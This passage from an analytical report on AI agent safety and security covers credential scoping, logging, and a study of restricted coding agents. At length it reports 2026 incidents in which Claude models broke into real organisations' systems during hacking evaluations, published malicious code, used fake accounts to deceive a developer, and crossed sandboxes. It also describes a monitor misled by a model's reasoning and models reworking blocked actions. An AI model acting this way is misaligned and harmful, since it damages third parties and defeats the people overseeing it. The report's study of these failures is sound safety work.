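Attacks or tests revealed most of these weaknesses, but they matter for accidents too. A well-meaning employee can paste in a destructive instruction without understanding it, and an agent can upload the wrong file to an approved service. Anthropic now treats each permitted address as permission to use everything available there, which is the right way to calculate a blast radius. Losing live monitoring may matter even more for accidents than for attacks, since staff take longer to repair a mistake they cannot see.

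Isolation also caused a failure. At first, Claude ran entirely inside Cowork's virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, users could not ask Claude what was wrong. Anthropic moved the part that talks to the user out of the virtual machine and kept code execution inside.

Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software held up throughout and that the failures were in components Anthropic had written itself. The account does not compare the harm from accidents before and after containment, so the case for containment rests on reasoning and individual incidents rather than a measured reduction in harm.

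### Credentials that expire and logs

Short-lived credentials help much more when an agent finds a forgotten credential than when it misuses one it needs for its current task. Suppose a developer leaves a credential in a file, and an agent finds it at a random moment during the next 30 days. A credential that lasts the whole month will still work, but one that lasts an hour will work in only one case out of 720. The credential an agent needs for its current task, however, has to be valid, and a harmful command may take only seconds.

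Temporary access also shows what people actually need. Barrett and colleagues suggest using records of requests for temporary access to find tasks that should have a safer routine method.

Logs can shorten the time it takes to detect and repair a mistake, though they do not prevent it. Saltzer and Schroeder call a similar idea *compromise recording*. They compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the owner will see the damage. They doubted its value in computers because a clever intruder can erase the traces. This objection is much weaker for accidents, since no one is trying to alter the log.

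A log is useful only if its entries are specific enough for an investigator to learn what happened and why, as in "the agent deleted table 14 for ticket 5093" rather than "the agent opened a command line." At Google, staff who look at a customer's data can attach the case number to the log entry, and software checks that the data belong to the customer in that case. The same check would catch an agent that opened the wrong customer's file by mistake.

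### Harm that the permissions allow

All these controls check whether a component may perform an action, but a permitted action can still be wrong. For example, an agent with permission to issue refunds of up to €100 might refund a customer who never paid. Its credential would be valid, the amount would be within the limit, and the log would show an ordinary refund. Preventing this requires checking the facts, such as by comparing the refund with the payment record.

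An agent can do a lot of harm with a small permission if it uses it often. If the same agent misreads a policy and refunds 3,000 customers €80 each, the company loses €240,000, although no refund broke the €100 limit. The blast radius of a repeatable action is the limit on each action multiplied by the number of times the agent can repeat it before somebody notices. The company could reduce it by requiring a person to approve further refunds once the daily total passes, for example, €2,000.

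Slow drift is harder to notice. An agent might adjust a warehouse's standing order each day, with a limit of 5% per change. If it raises the order by 1% a day, each change is well within the limit, but the order doubles in 70 days (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2.0). Comparing the order with last year's, or limiting the total change per month, would catch the drift that day-to-day comparisons miss. Google recommends a similar limit for its automated systems, called a *change budget*. When the automation has used up the budget, a person has to decide whether to grant more.

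An agent's permissions also accumulate. An administrator adds one to solve an urgent problem and nobody removes it, so the damage the agent could do grows even though no single addition looked dangerous.

### Controls that do little against accidents

Some important security controls, such as *authentication* (checking who is making a request), depend on there being an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder calculate that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which a computer trying a million a second would exhaust in less than half a second. Trying every eight-letter password would take more than two days. The longer password slows down a thief who has to guess it, but it doesn't restrict an agent whose owner has given it the password.

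Authentication helps indirectly. If each agent has its own identity, the company can give it narrower permissions than its user has, and the log shows which agent acted.

Keeping a system's design secret is weak protection even against attackers, and Saltzer and Schroeder advised against relying on it. Secrecy can also contribute to accidents, because staff who do not know what a token permits cannot judge where it is safe to keep it. Encrypting a database does not stop an agent from deleting it. Prompt injection filters find nothing when nobody has hidden an instruction.

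Some safety controls provide no security. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that some widely used computers of the 1970s had features for preventing mistakes but gave no protection against a determined user. They did not count these features as security, because anyone who wanted to get past them could. An "Are you sure?" prompt is a safety control in this sense, and a designer should not list it among the defences against an intruder.

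### What strict policies cost

Restrictions also stop useful work. To measure how much, *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 combinations of model and coding tool the same 89 tasks under three policies, with three attempts at each task under each policy. The first policy imposed no restrictions, and the second removed administrator rights. The third and strictest also limited network access to a list of 205 internet domains and let the agent write only in a few folders.

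All 12 models did worse under the strictest policy. Their success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest cost increase, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points. A company that chooses a model based on tests without restrictions may therefore choose the wrong one.

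Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest policy, for example because they required installing a program in a protected folder. On the other 82, the outcomes across all 12 combinations were:

| Outcome | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
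| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The agents hardly ever stopped earlier than before. They kept working until time ran out or they produced something wrong, although stopping and reporting the obstacle would often be safer. Davidovich and colleagues did not tell the agents about the restrictions, and agents that knew the rules might have wasted less effort.

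The losses were also predictable. The strictest policy broke the standard solution for 32 of the 82 tasks, and the success rate on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. A company could therefore test its routine procedures under a planned policy to see which ones break before restricting any agent.

The study measured how much the restrictions reduced performance but not how much harm they prevented, so it cannot show whether they are worthwhile. Wrong solutions became about a fifth more common, which suggests that tighter limits can increase one kind of failure while reducing the damage from another. In the example of the 40 databases, the narrow credential would reduce expected damage overall unless it made harmful commands almost five times as frequent. A wrong solution is not the same as a harmful command, but the comparison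 suggests that restrictions can usually reduce performance somewhat and still be worthwhile.

The larger danger is that people stop using the control. Saltzer and Schroeder included *psychological acceptability* among their eight principles, meaning that a protection should be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly. Barrett and colleagues warn that staff without a suitable test environment will run their tests in production. They also describe an emergency override that bypasses the usual permissions and can become an everyday tool unless colleagues review each use. At Google, a team may review the past week's overrides together. If the same task keeps requiring one, the team probably needs a safer routine way to do it.

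Suppose the firm with 40 databases adopts the narrow credentials, but staff find them so inconvenient that they go back to the broad credential for a quarter of the work. The expected loss is then 0.75 × €20,000 + 0.25 × €98,000 = €39,500 a year. A looser policy with an expected loss of €30,000 would be safer if everybody followed it. The blast radius would also return to €400,000, because the broad credential would still exist.

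## Components that behave like attackers without hostile intent

A broad credential that staff keep for convenience does no damage until something finds it. Many safety controls rely on the fact that faulty components, such as worn valves and noisy lines, don't search for such gaps as thieves do. But an AI agent whose task is blocked may try one route after another until one works, without any wish to harm anyone. In 2026, Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models had done this during cybersecurity tests and had broken into the systems of real organisations.

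### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

All four cases were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AI companies run them before release to learn how much a model could help a hacker. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what they could do.

Each model's instructions stated that it had no internet access but did not state which systems it was allowed to attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left the machines connected to the open internet, and neither company knew. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and nobody intervened.

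| Model | How the exercise went wrong | What the model did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Took over a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded users' data and, in one run, deleted an account | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
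| Claude Mythos 5 | It found credentials in the exercise that led to the real internet | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's live database | Time ran out while it was preparing another malicious package |
| An unreleased research model | Its target switched off automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |

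Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It could initially reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The fourth incident, from January, was found in August in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

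### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. The models had been given a false statement about their surroundings, and realistic targets are normal in such exercises. They pursued no goal of their own and used a path that was already open, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out. The most recent model had stopped after identifying its target as real, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign.

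On this account, the incidents resemble the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Each model's instructions gave it what Leveson would call a wrong process model, and it acted sensibly on that. The remedy would be to close the connection and correct the instructions.

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had blamed both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. On 9 September, Anthropic published a full assessment that named these faults *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made strong claims in July about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

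Anthropic changed its view of whether a well-behaved model would have acted as these models did. It still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. It also found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did, worked with other agents or pursued anything beyond the assigned task.

### What changed when the evidence changed

The main evidence comes from reruns in which Anthropic stopped a recorded transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue many times. If a model attacks a system only because it thinks the system is a simulation, it should stop when it sees signs that the system is real.

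Added signs of realism did not make Mythos 5 less likely to publish the malicious software. In reruns from the point where it was about to commit to publishing, these signs raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated route to the same end in 22% of reruns.

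Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the system was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the run's output one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. It once wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then talked itself back into believing it was in a simulation.

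Momentum seems to be part of the explanation. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end, even if the model still has the text in its context.

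Opus 4.7 showed a different pattern. When asked during the attack, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the company's system. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it always answered that it had none. Evidence about permission changed its behaviour a great deal. Extra evidence that the company was real had little effect, as one would expect, since the model usually answered that it was real anyway.

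| Change to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Reruns that touched the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the activity that remained after the notice was reading, such as opening public pages.

The reruns also weakened the hopeful sign from July. When Anthropic replayed the research model from the moment it recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

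Anthropic could still get that model to stop by changing its instructions so that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. With this change, the model gave up in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone. When the reruns started from a later point, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times in its real run. Both results suggest that a working exit would have prevented some of the harm.

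These experiments have weaknesses. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the results and could not check all of them by hand. The reruns started from transcripts in which the model had often already misbehaved, which may have encouraged it to continue. The models' answers depended on how the questions were worded. Tools for reading the models' internal activity showed some signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic calls that evidence inconclusive. The comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts are the most reliable part, because a biased classifier would distort both sides in much the same way. The Opus 4.6 incident has had only a preliminary assessment.

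### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic also built new exercises on a simulated internet, none of which could be solved inside the permitted area. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model took an action such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in 31% and 33%.

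The drop is large, but the figures do not estimate how often such harm would occur in ordinary use. A second AI system ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly stated that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Newer models did not always do better, since Opus 4.6, one of the older models tested, caused severe harm in only 21% of runs.

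A second set of exercises gave the models ordinary software work that they could not finish without crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models here too, but by its own figures the older Sonnet 4.6 tried more often, in 70% of runs. These results matter more to most companies than the hacking exercises do, because nobody had asked the models to attack anything.

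All of this is Anthropic's account of its own models. The company signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, for an investigation with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of 5 December 2026, METR had not published its findings.

Two other METR publications from this period could be mistaken for that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment, so outsiders may also be unable to check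 all of the incident report when it appears.

### A similar incident with the internet left on deliberately

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, helps show how much depended on the false statement about internet access. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on simulated networks with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real developer and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The developer never approved the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

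Some of these exercises were faulty because the instructions put off limits the network that a solution required. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. An explicit prohibition had stopped Opus 4.7 completely in Anthropic's reruns, but Mythos 5 did not reliably obey one that ruled out the only way to finish the task.

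The incident also limits what can be concluded from the lack of concealment in the other four. AISI told The Record that the agent's activity showed "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviors", and accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the incident. The deception targeted outsiders who stood between the model and its goal. Deceiving the model's own supervisors would be different and more worrying, but a model that misleads outsiders to finish a task has at least part of what it would need to mislead its supervisors.

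Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved much better in replications of this incident. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were more careful because they recognised a test. Safety engineers can usually assume that a component such as a bolt behaves the same in tests as in use. Without that assumption, a falling rate of harm in tests is weaker evidence about harm in use.

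### Mistakes and misalignment in DeepMind's categories

Google DeepMind proposed a way to decide between the safety and security approaches a year before these incidents. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) divide the risks of advanced AI into four categories:

- *Misuse*: a person uses the AI to cause harm that its developer did not intend.
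- *Misalignment*: the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- *Mistakes*: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- *Structural risks*: harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no single one is at fault.

The argument for treating mistakes and misalignment differently has two premises: misalignment involves an adversary, the AI, while mistakes do not, and ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and backup systems, works well against failures that no adversary is directing. On this argument, ordinary safety engineering should be enough for mistakes, but a possibly misaligned AI calls for the controls a company would use against an untrusted employee, such as restricted access, monitoring and logs. Shah and colleagues accept that real cases can fall into more than one category.

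The category depends on what the AI knows, which is difficult to establish in the 2026 incidents. Opus 4.7 stated that the company was real, claimed permission, and gave up the claim as soon as somebody questioned it. Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated while ignoring evidence that it could recognise in isolation. It also acknowledged possible real harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. Engineers cannot easily choose controls based on what an AI knows when its answers depend this much on how the question is framed.

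A model may recognise that an attack would cause harm and still carry it out. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated versions of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed the same pattern less strongly. These attacks look like misalignment by DeepMind's definition, but the model seems to have been finishing a task rather than opposing its developer.

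Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

### Agents that act on their controllers

A 2026 essay that applies Leveson's control model to loss of control over AI also treats the problem as one of security, but for a different reason. It argues that capable agents can act back on their controllers.

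In Leveson's model, the controlled process may behave badly, but a process such as a chemical reactor does not change its operators' instructions. An AI agent with enough access could change its own permissions, alter the logs its supervisors read, or persuade them that nothing is wrong. If it can, an analyst who treats the controller as fixed will model the system incorrectly, because the agent and its supervisors can each control the other. Security engineers are used to this, since intruders routinely disable alarms.

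A component needs to be treated as a security problem when it selects an action because that action gets past a control. A system that tries several actions and keeps whichever one works can do this without any concept of an enemy. Being able to affect a control is not enough, since many things with no aims damage their controls. The Therac-25's beam, for example, overwhelmed the machine's own dose monitors, and an independent sensor was enough to deal with it.

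Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after a run, would have caught Mythos 5's actions in the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of them, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. There is no good evidence that Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning to influence a monitor, so this looks more like an accidental failure, as with the Therac-25's beam, than deliberate deception. The same bias misled both the model and its monitor, which makes this a common-cause failure.

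The other example comes from a limited number of reruns with Claude Code's auto mode switched on. Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, and after a denial the model often tried a slightly different version of the same action. These variations were simple and usually blocked again, so Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped the attack. But a model that reworks blocked actions is choosing them by whether they get past a control. It no longer fits this report's definition of a non-adversarial component, which does not try to defeat the controls around it.

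### The debate about a security mindset

Writers on AI alignment argued about this question long before agents were capable enough to test it. The security expert Bruce Schneier had popularised the phrase *security mindset* in a 2008 essay. He wrote that most engineers think about how to make a thing work, while security people think about how it could be made to fail. His example was a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by post. His first thought was that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

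Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, refined the idea in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). He distinguishes designers who add defences against the attacks they have thought of from designers who remove the assumptions a system depends on. In one of his examples, an ordinarily paranoid designer imagines a thief copying a file of passwords and adds protection around the file. A designer with a security mindset has the computer store only scrambled values from which nobody can easily recover the passwords, so the system no longer depends on the file staying secret.

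Security engineering can apply to AI even when the AI is not hostile. In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), Scott Garrabrant argued that strong optimisation enlarges small errors. If a designer's measure of success is almost right, a weak search finds ordinary solutions, for which the measure works well. A strong search covers many more possibilities and tends to settle on the few where the measure is wrong, because some of those score highest. The designer's assumptions then fail in the same places an attacker would have targeted, even without an attacker.

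Critics reject the comparison with computer security. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), considers security an unusual field whose lessons do not transfer well to machine learning, because in security clever people deliberately try to break the system. He remarks that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values. The broader objection is that if training gives an AI decent aims, it has no reason to look for holes in its safeguards, so designers would do better to work on those aims than on defenses against the AI.

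Yudkowsky's position is closer to this than it first appears. His *non-adversarial principle* is that designers should never rely on safeguards to contain a system that searches for ways around them. Under this principle, a design has failed if the system runs such a search, even if the search finds nothing. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely ordinary training is to produce a system that does not run the search.

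The 2026 incidents give each side some support. Garrabrant's argument describes them well, because models with no hostile aim found a faulty network connection that two companies had missed. The critics can point out that the research model gave up in every rerun that offered it a way out when its target disappeared, and that Opus 4.7 stayed away from the real company when an operator told it to, whereas intruders do not stop when asked. Seven runs of four models cannot settle either side's general claim about much more capable systems.

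### Search pressure

The common factor in these cases is *search pressure*, defined here as the number and variety of routes to its goal that a component tries before it gives up. A noisy line has none. PocketOS's coding agent had some, since it responded to an obstacle by searching unrelated files until it found a token. When the research model lost its target, it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets.

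A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a fraction *g* of the possible routes leads through a gap in the controls, and a component tries *n* of them at random. The probability that it finds a gap is

1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ.

If *g* is 1 in 10,000, a part that fails once, in a random direction, gets through with probability 0.01%. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in its run. If each were a separate random try, the probability would be 17%. But a capable model reads documentation and follows up whatever looks promising, rather than trying routes at random. If its guesses were 20 times better than chance, the probability would be about 98%. The formula does not include the component's motive. The inputs are invented apart from the length of the run, and many actions in a real run are not new routes.

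The calculation also shows how testing a barrier with random faults can falsely reassure engineers. Such tests estimate *g*, but even when *g* is very small, an agent under strong search pressure may find the gap on most of its long runs.

Search pressure depends heavily on the situation. In July, Anthropic knew of six runs out of 141,006 that had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one in five of its runs at AISI. These rates cover different models and count different things, so the gap between them can't be attributed to any one cause. Still, in most of the bad runs the intended route was closed or had stopped working, a pattern that an average over all runs conceals. Anthropic now advises testers to confirm beforehand that every exercise can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to finish it.

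By the same logic, it advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is only a factual claim, so if a searching agent discovers that it does have access, the sentence gives it no instruction to stay offline.

Training also affects search pressure. Anthropic experimentally trained a model on 80 flawed tasks in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to score well. It had not behaved as badly before this training. The opposite kind of training uses tasks with a real obstacle and rewards the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on a few such tasks but released a version trained without them, partly because it suspected that the tasks made the model lazy and partly because employees found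 the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake.

That decision shows why reducing search pressure is difficult. Customers pay for agents that do not give up at the first error message, but an agent persistent enough to work around a broken test can also work around a broken permission system. Developers want a model that tries many approaches but stays within its authority. Training one requires tasks that make the limits of that authority clear, but users often leave them unclear, as the tests of auto mode on ambiguous requests showed.

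### Choosing between intent, knowledge and search pressure

The three criteria give different answers for the same incidents.

| Criterion | Opus 4.7 | Research model | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: did it aim to do harm? | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Knowledge: did it treat the target as real? | Yes, but it claimed permission | Not until the end | Rarely, despite strong evidence |
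| Search pressure: did it look beyond the exercise? | Yes, after about 1,800 actions on the intended target | Yes, after the target disappeared | Yes, from early in the run |

This report has so far used intent to tell safety failures from security failures, and by that test all these incidents are safety failures. Intent is still the right test for assigning responsibility. It also affects what happens after a control holds, because a thief stopped by a locked door may return next month with better tools, while an agent stops trying when its run ends. Earlier sections also used intent as a guide to which controls work, but it no longer serves that purpose for components that search, since a sandbox with one open connection failed against models without hostile intent.

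Establishing whether a model knows that a system is real is most useful for predicting whether information will help. A model that mistakes a real system for a fake one may stop when corrected, as the research model did in every rerun where Anthropic wrote the correction into its reasoning. A model that knows the system is real and carries on needs a barrier. Mythos 5's own account suggested that it was mistaken, but in the reruns it behaved more like a model that knew, so a designer who relied on its account would have chosen correction, the weaker remedy.

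Search pressure is the best of the three for deciding how severely to test a barrier. Engineers can observe it by giving the agent a blocked task and counting the routes it tries, without having to determine what the model believes. They can also reduce it by giving the agent a clear scope, a solvable task and a way to give up, which would have no effect on a hostile attacker.

Counting attempts to measure search pressure can miss a model with hostile aims, however, because such a model might make few attempts in tests and wait for a better opportunity. Anthropic found nothing like this in the four incidents, but AISI's doubt about whether newer models recognise tests applies here too. Low search pressure in a test therefore does not justify removing the controls that would be needed against an insider, although high search pressure does justify adding them, whatever the model's motives.

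AISI (2026) handles its own incident in much this way. It holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and it investigates the models' behaviour separately. Anthropic similarly asks its testing partners to have the model try to escape the sandbox before an exercise begins, so that it can find any gaps while the internet is disconnected. People watch the test closely, and the model is told to stop and report if it escapes.

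## Standards, laws and incident handling

AISI could investigate its test environment and its models separately, but a company with separate safety and security departments usually has to send a report to one of them first. The choice affects what the staff look for, how soon they change the system and whom they tell. For example, the PocketOS deletion had no attacker, but it involved a token, an access rule and lost data, which a security department usually handles.

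### The deletion as a safety matter

Suppose Railway had handled the deletion the way a rail operator or chemical company handles an accident. An engineer would first enter it in the *hazard log*, a register that lists each known hazard's causes, severity, likelihood and controls, and the person responsible for it. The entry, H-1 from the earlier analysis (the unintended loss of production data), would stay open until somebody showed that the controls were adequate.

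Investigators would then look for every contributing condition, including the agent's behaviour and the way PocketOS stored its tokens. While they worked, Railway could restrict use, for example by blocking volume deletions made through the API, much as California's DMV kept Waymo's driverless cars off freeways. A hosting company can change its service for all customers at once, whereas a carmaker has to recall thousands of vehicles to apply a remedy.

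The last step is to revise the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A hypothetical safety case for Railway might have claimed that customers could reverse any deletion for 48 hours, with a test on the website as evidence. The accident would disprove that claim for the API. Engineers would then need new evidence for every way to make a deletion and would have to recheck any other claim that relied on the 48-hour window.

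### The deletion as a security matter

A security department would start from a vulnerability report, for example that a token made for managing web domains can delete a volume and make its backups unavailable. Staff would decide whether this is a vulnerability, score its severity, write a patch, and publish an advisory once customers are protected.

Many companies score severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within one security authority, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

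impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*))

exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *K* × *P* × *U*

*C*, *I* and *A* are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four terms measure how easily an attacker can use the flaw. *V* depends on where the attack can come from, *K* on how complex it is, *P* on what privileges it needs, and *U* on whether another person has to do something.

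The deletion exposed no data, so *C* = 0, but it destroyed data and stopped the service, so *I* = *A* = 0.56, the highest value. An attacker could use the flaw over the internet (*V* = 0.85) with little difficulty (*K* = 0.77), an ordinary token (*P* = 0.62) and no help from anyone (*U* = 0.85). The impact is 5.18 and the exploitability 2.84, which gives a score of 8.1, or "high". If the assessor instead treats an account-wide token as a high privilege, *P* falls to 0.27 and the score to 6.5, or "medium".

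The formula has no term for how often the harm happens without an attacker. Two flaws could both score 8.1 even if agents trigger one every week and never trigger the other. The first would rank much higher in a hazard log, which records likelihood.

### Where a failure can fall between the two

The security and safety departments could both reasonably decline to handle the deletion. A security assessor might close the report because the token was valid, the API worked as documented and, according to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens were available. A safety engineer who deals with injuries might consider a database permission outside their job.

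Something similar may have happened at Railway in April, when an employee confirmed to a customer on the support forum that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. On either route, that answer would have led to someone being assigned to fix the bypass. Railway may have recorded the problem internally, but it did not fix it before PocketOS lost its database.

### Two kinds of resilience in the EU's AI Act

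The EU's AI Act makes the same division in a single article. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires these systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use ...". It lists attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

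A mistaken deletion by an agent in a high-risk system would come under paragraph 4, and a prompt injection under paragraph 5. An agent that searches for ways around its controls is harder to classify. It comes under paragraph 4 by default because it isn't a third party, but it may need the controls that providers would normally build for paragraph 5. A provider who reads paragraph 4 as requiring only spare parts and backups will not prepare for such an agent.

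Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites delayed technical standards as one reason. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

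The amendment also lets a provider meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by satisfying certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. The provider must still show separately that the system can cope with errors and faults, which Article 15 also covers.

Another change affects what counts as a "safety component", a category that brings many systems under the high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that software which only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically, but still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception is important because a provider's description of a product's purpose is a poor guide to what happens when the product fails.

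### Functional-safety documents for AI

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a factory press when a hand is in the way. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), from the international standards bodies, applies the idea to AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance, not binding requirements.

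The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing functional-safety standards. Class II does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify extra methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, they know of no adequate set of methods. The report also classifies AI by how closely it is involved in the safety function, from making the function's decisions to having no effect on it.

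The two scales are used together. A language model that decides when to stop the press would probably be in Class III and at the most demanding level of use. If the same model wrote shift reports on a separate network, it would be at the least demanding level, and its class would hardly matter. The scales are consistent with Snover's point that safety belongs to whole systems, and they give engineers a way to apply it.

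ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers harm from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. Developers have to derive the AI component's safety requirements from hazards to the whole vehicle, manage the training data as carefully as the software, and build a safety argument supported by evidence. They also have to keep checking that argument once the vehicles are on the road. If a driverless car entered a closed lane, that would count as evidence against the argument, even if every part had passed its tests. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers protection against attackers.

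### Security bodies that now cover accidents

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, led the work. The agencies use "safety" to mean only functional safety. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because the models may be unreliable and can invent information.

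A safety engineer could use much of the guidance. Operators should set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, keep a person involved when AI actively controls equipment, and compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. They should also send data out of the plant's network to the AI instead of giving the AI permanent access, which protects equally against intruders and an AI agent's mistakes.

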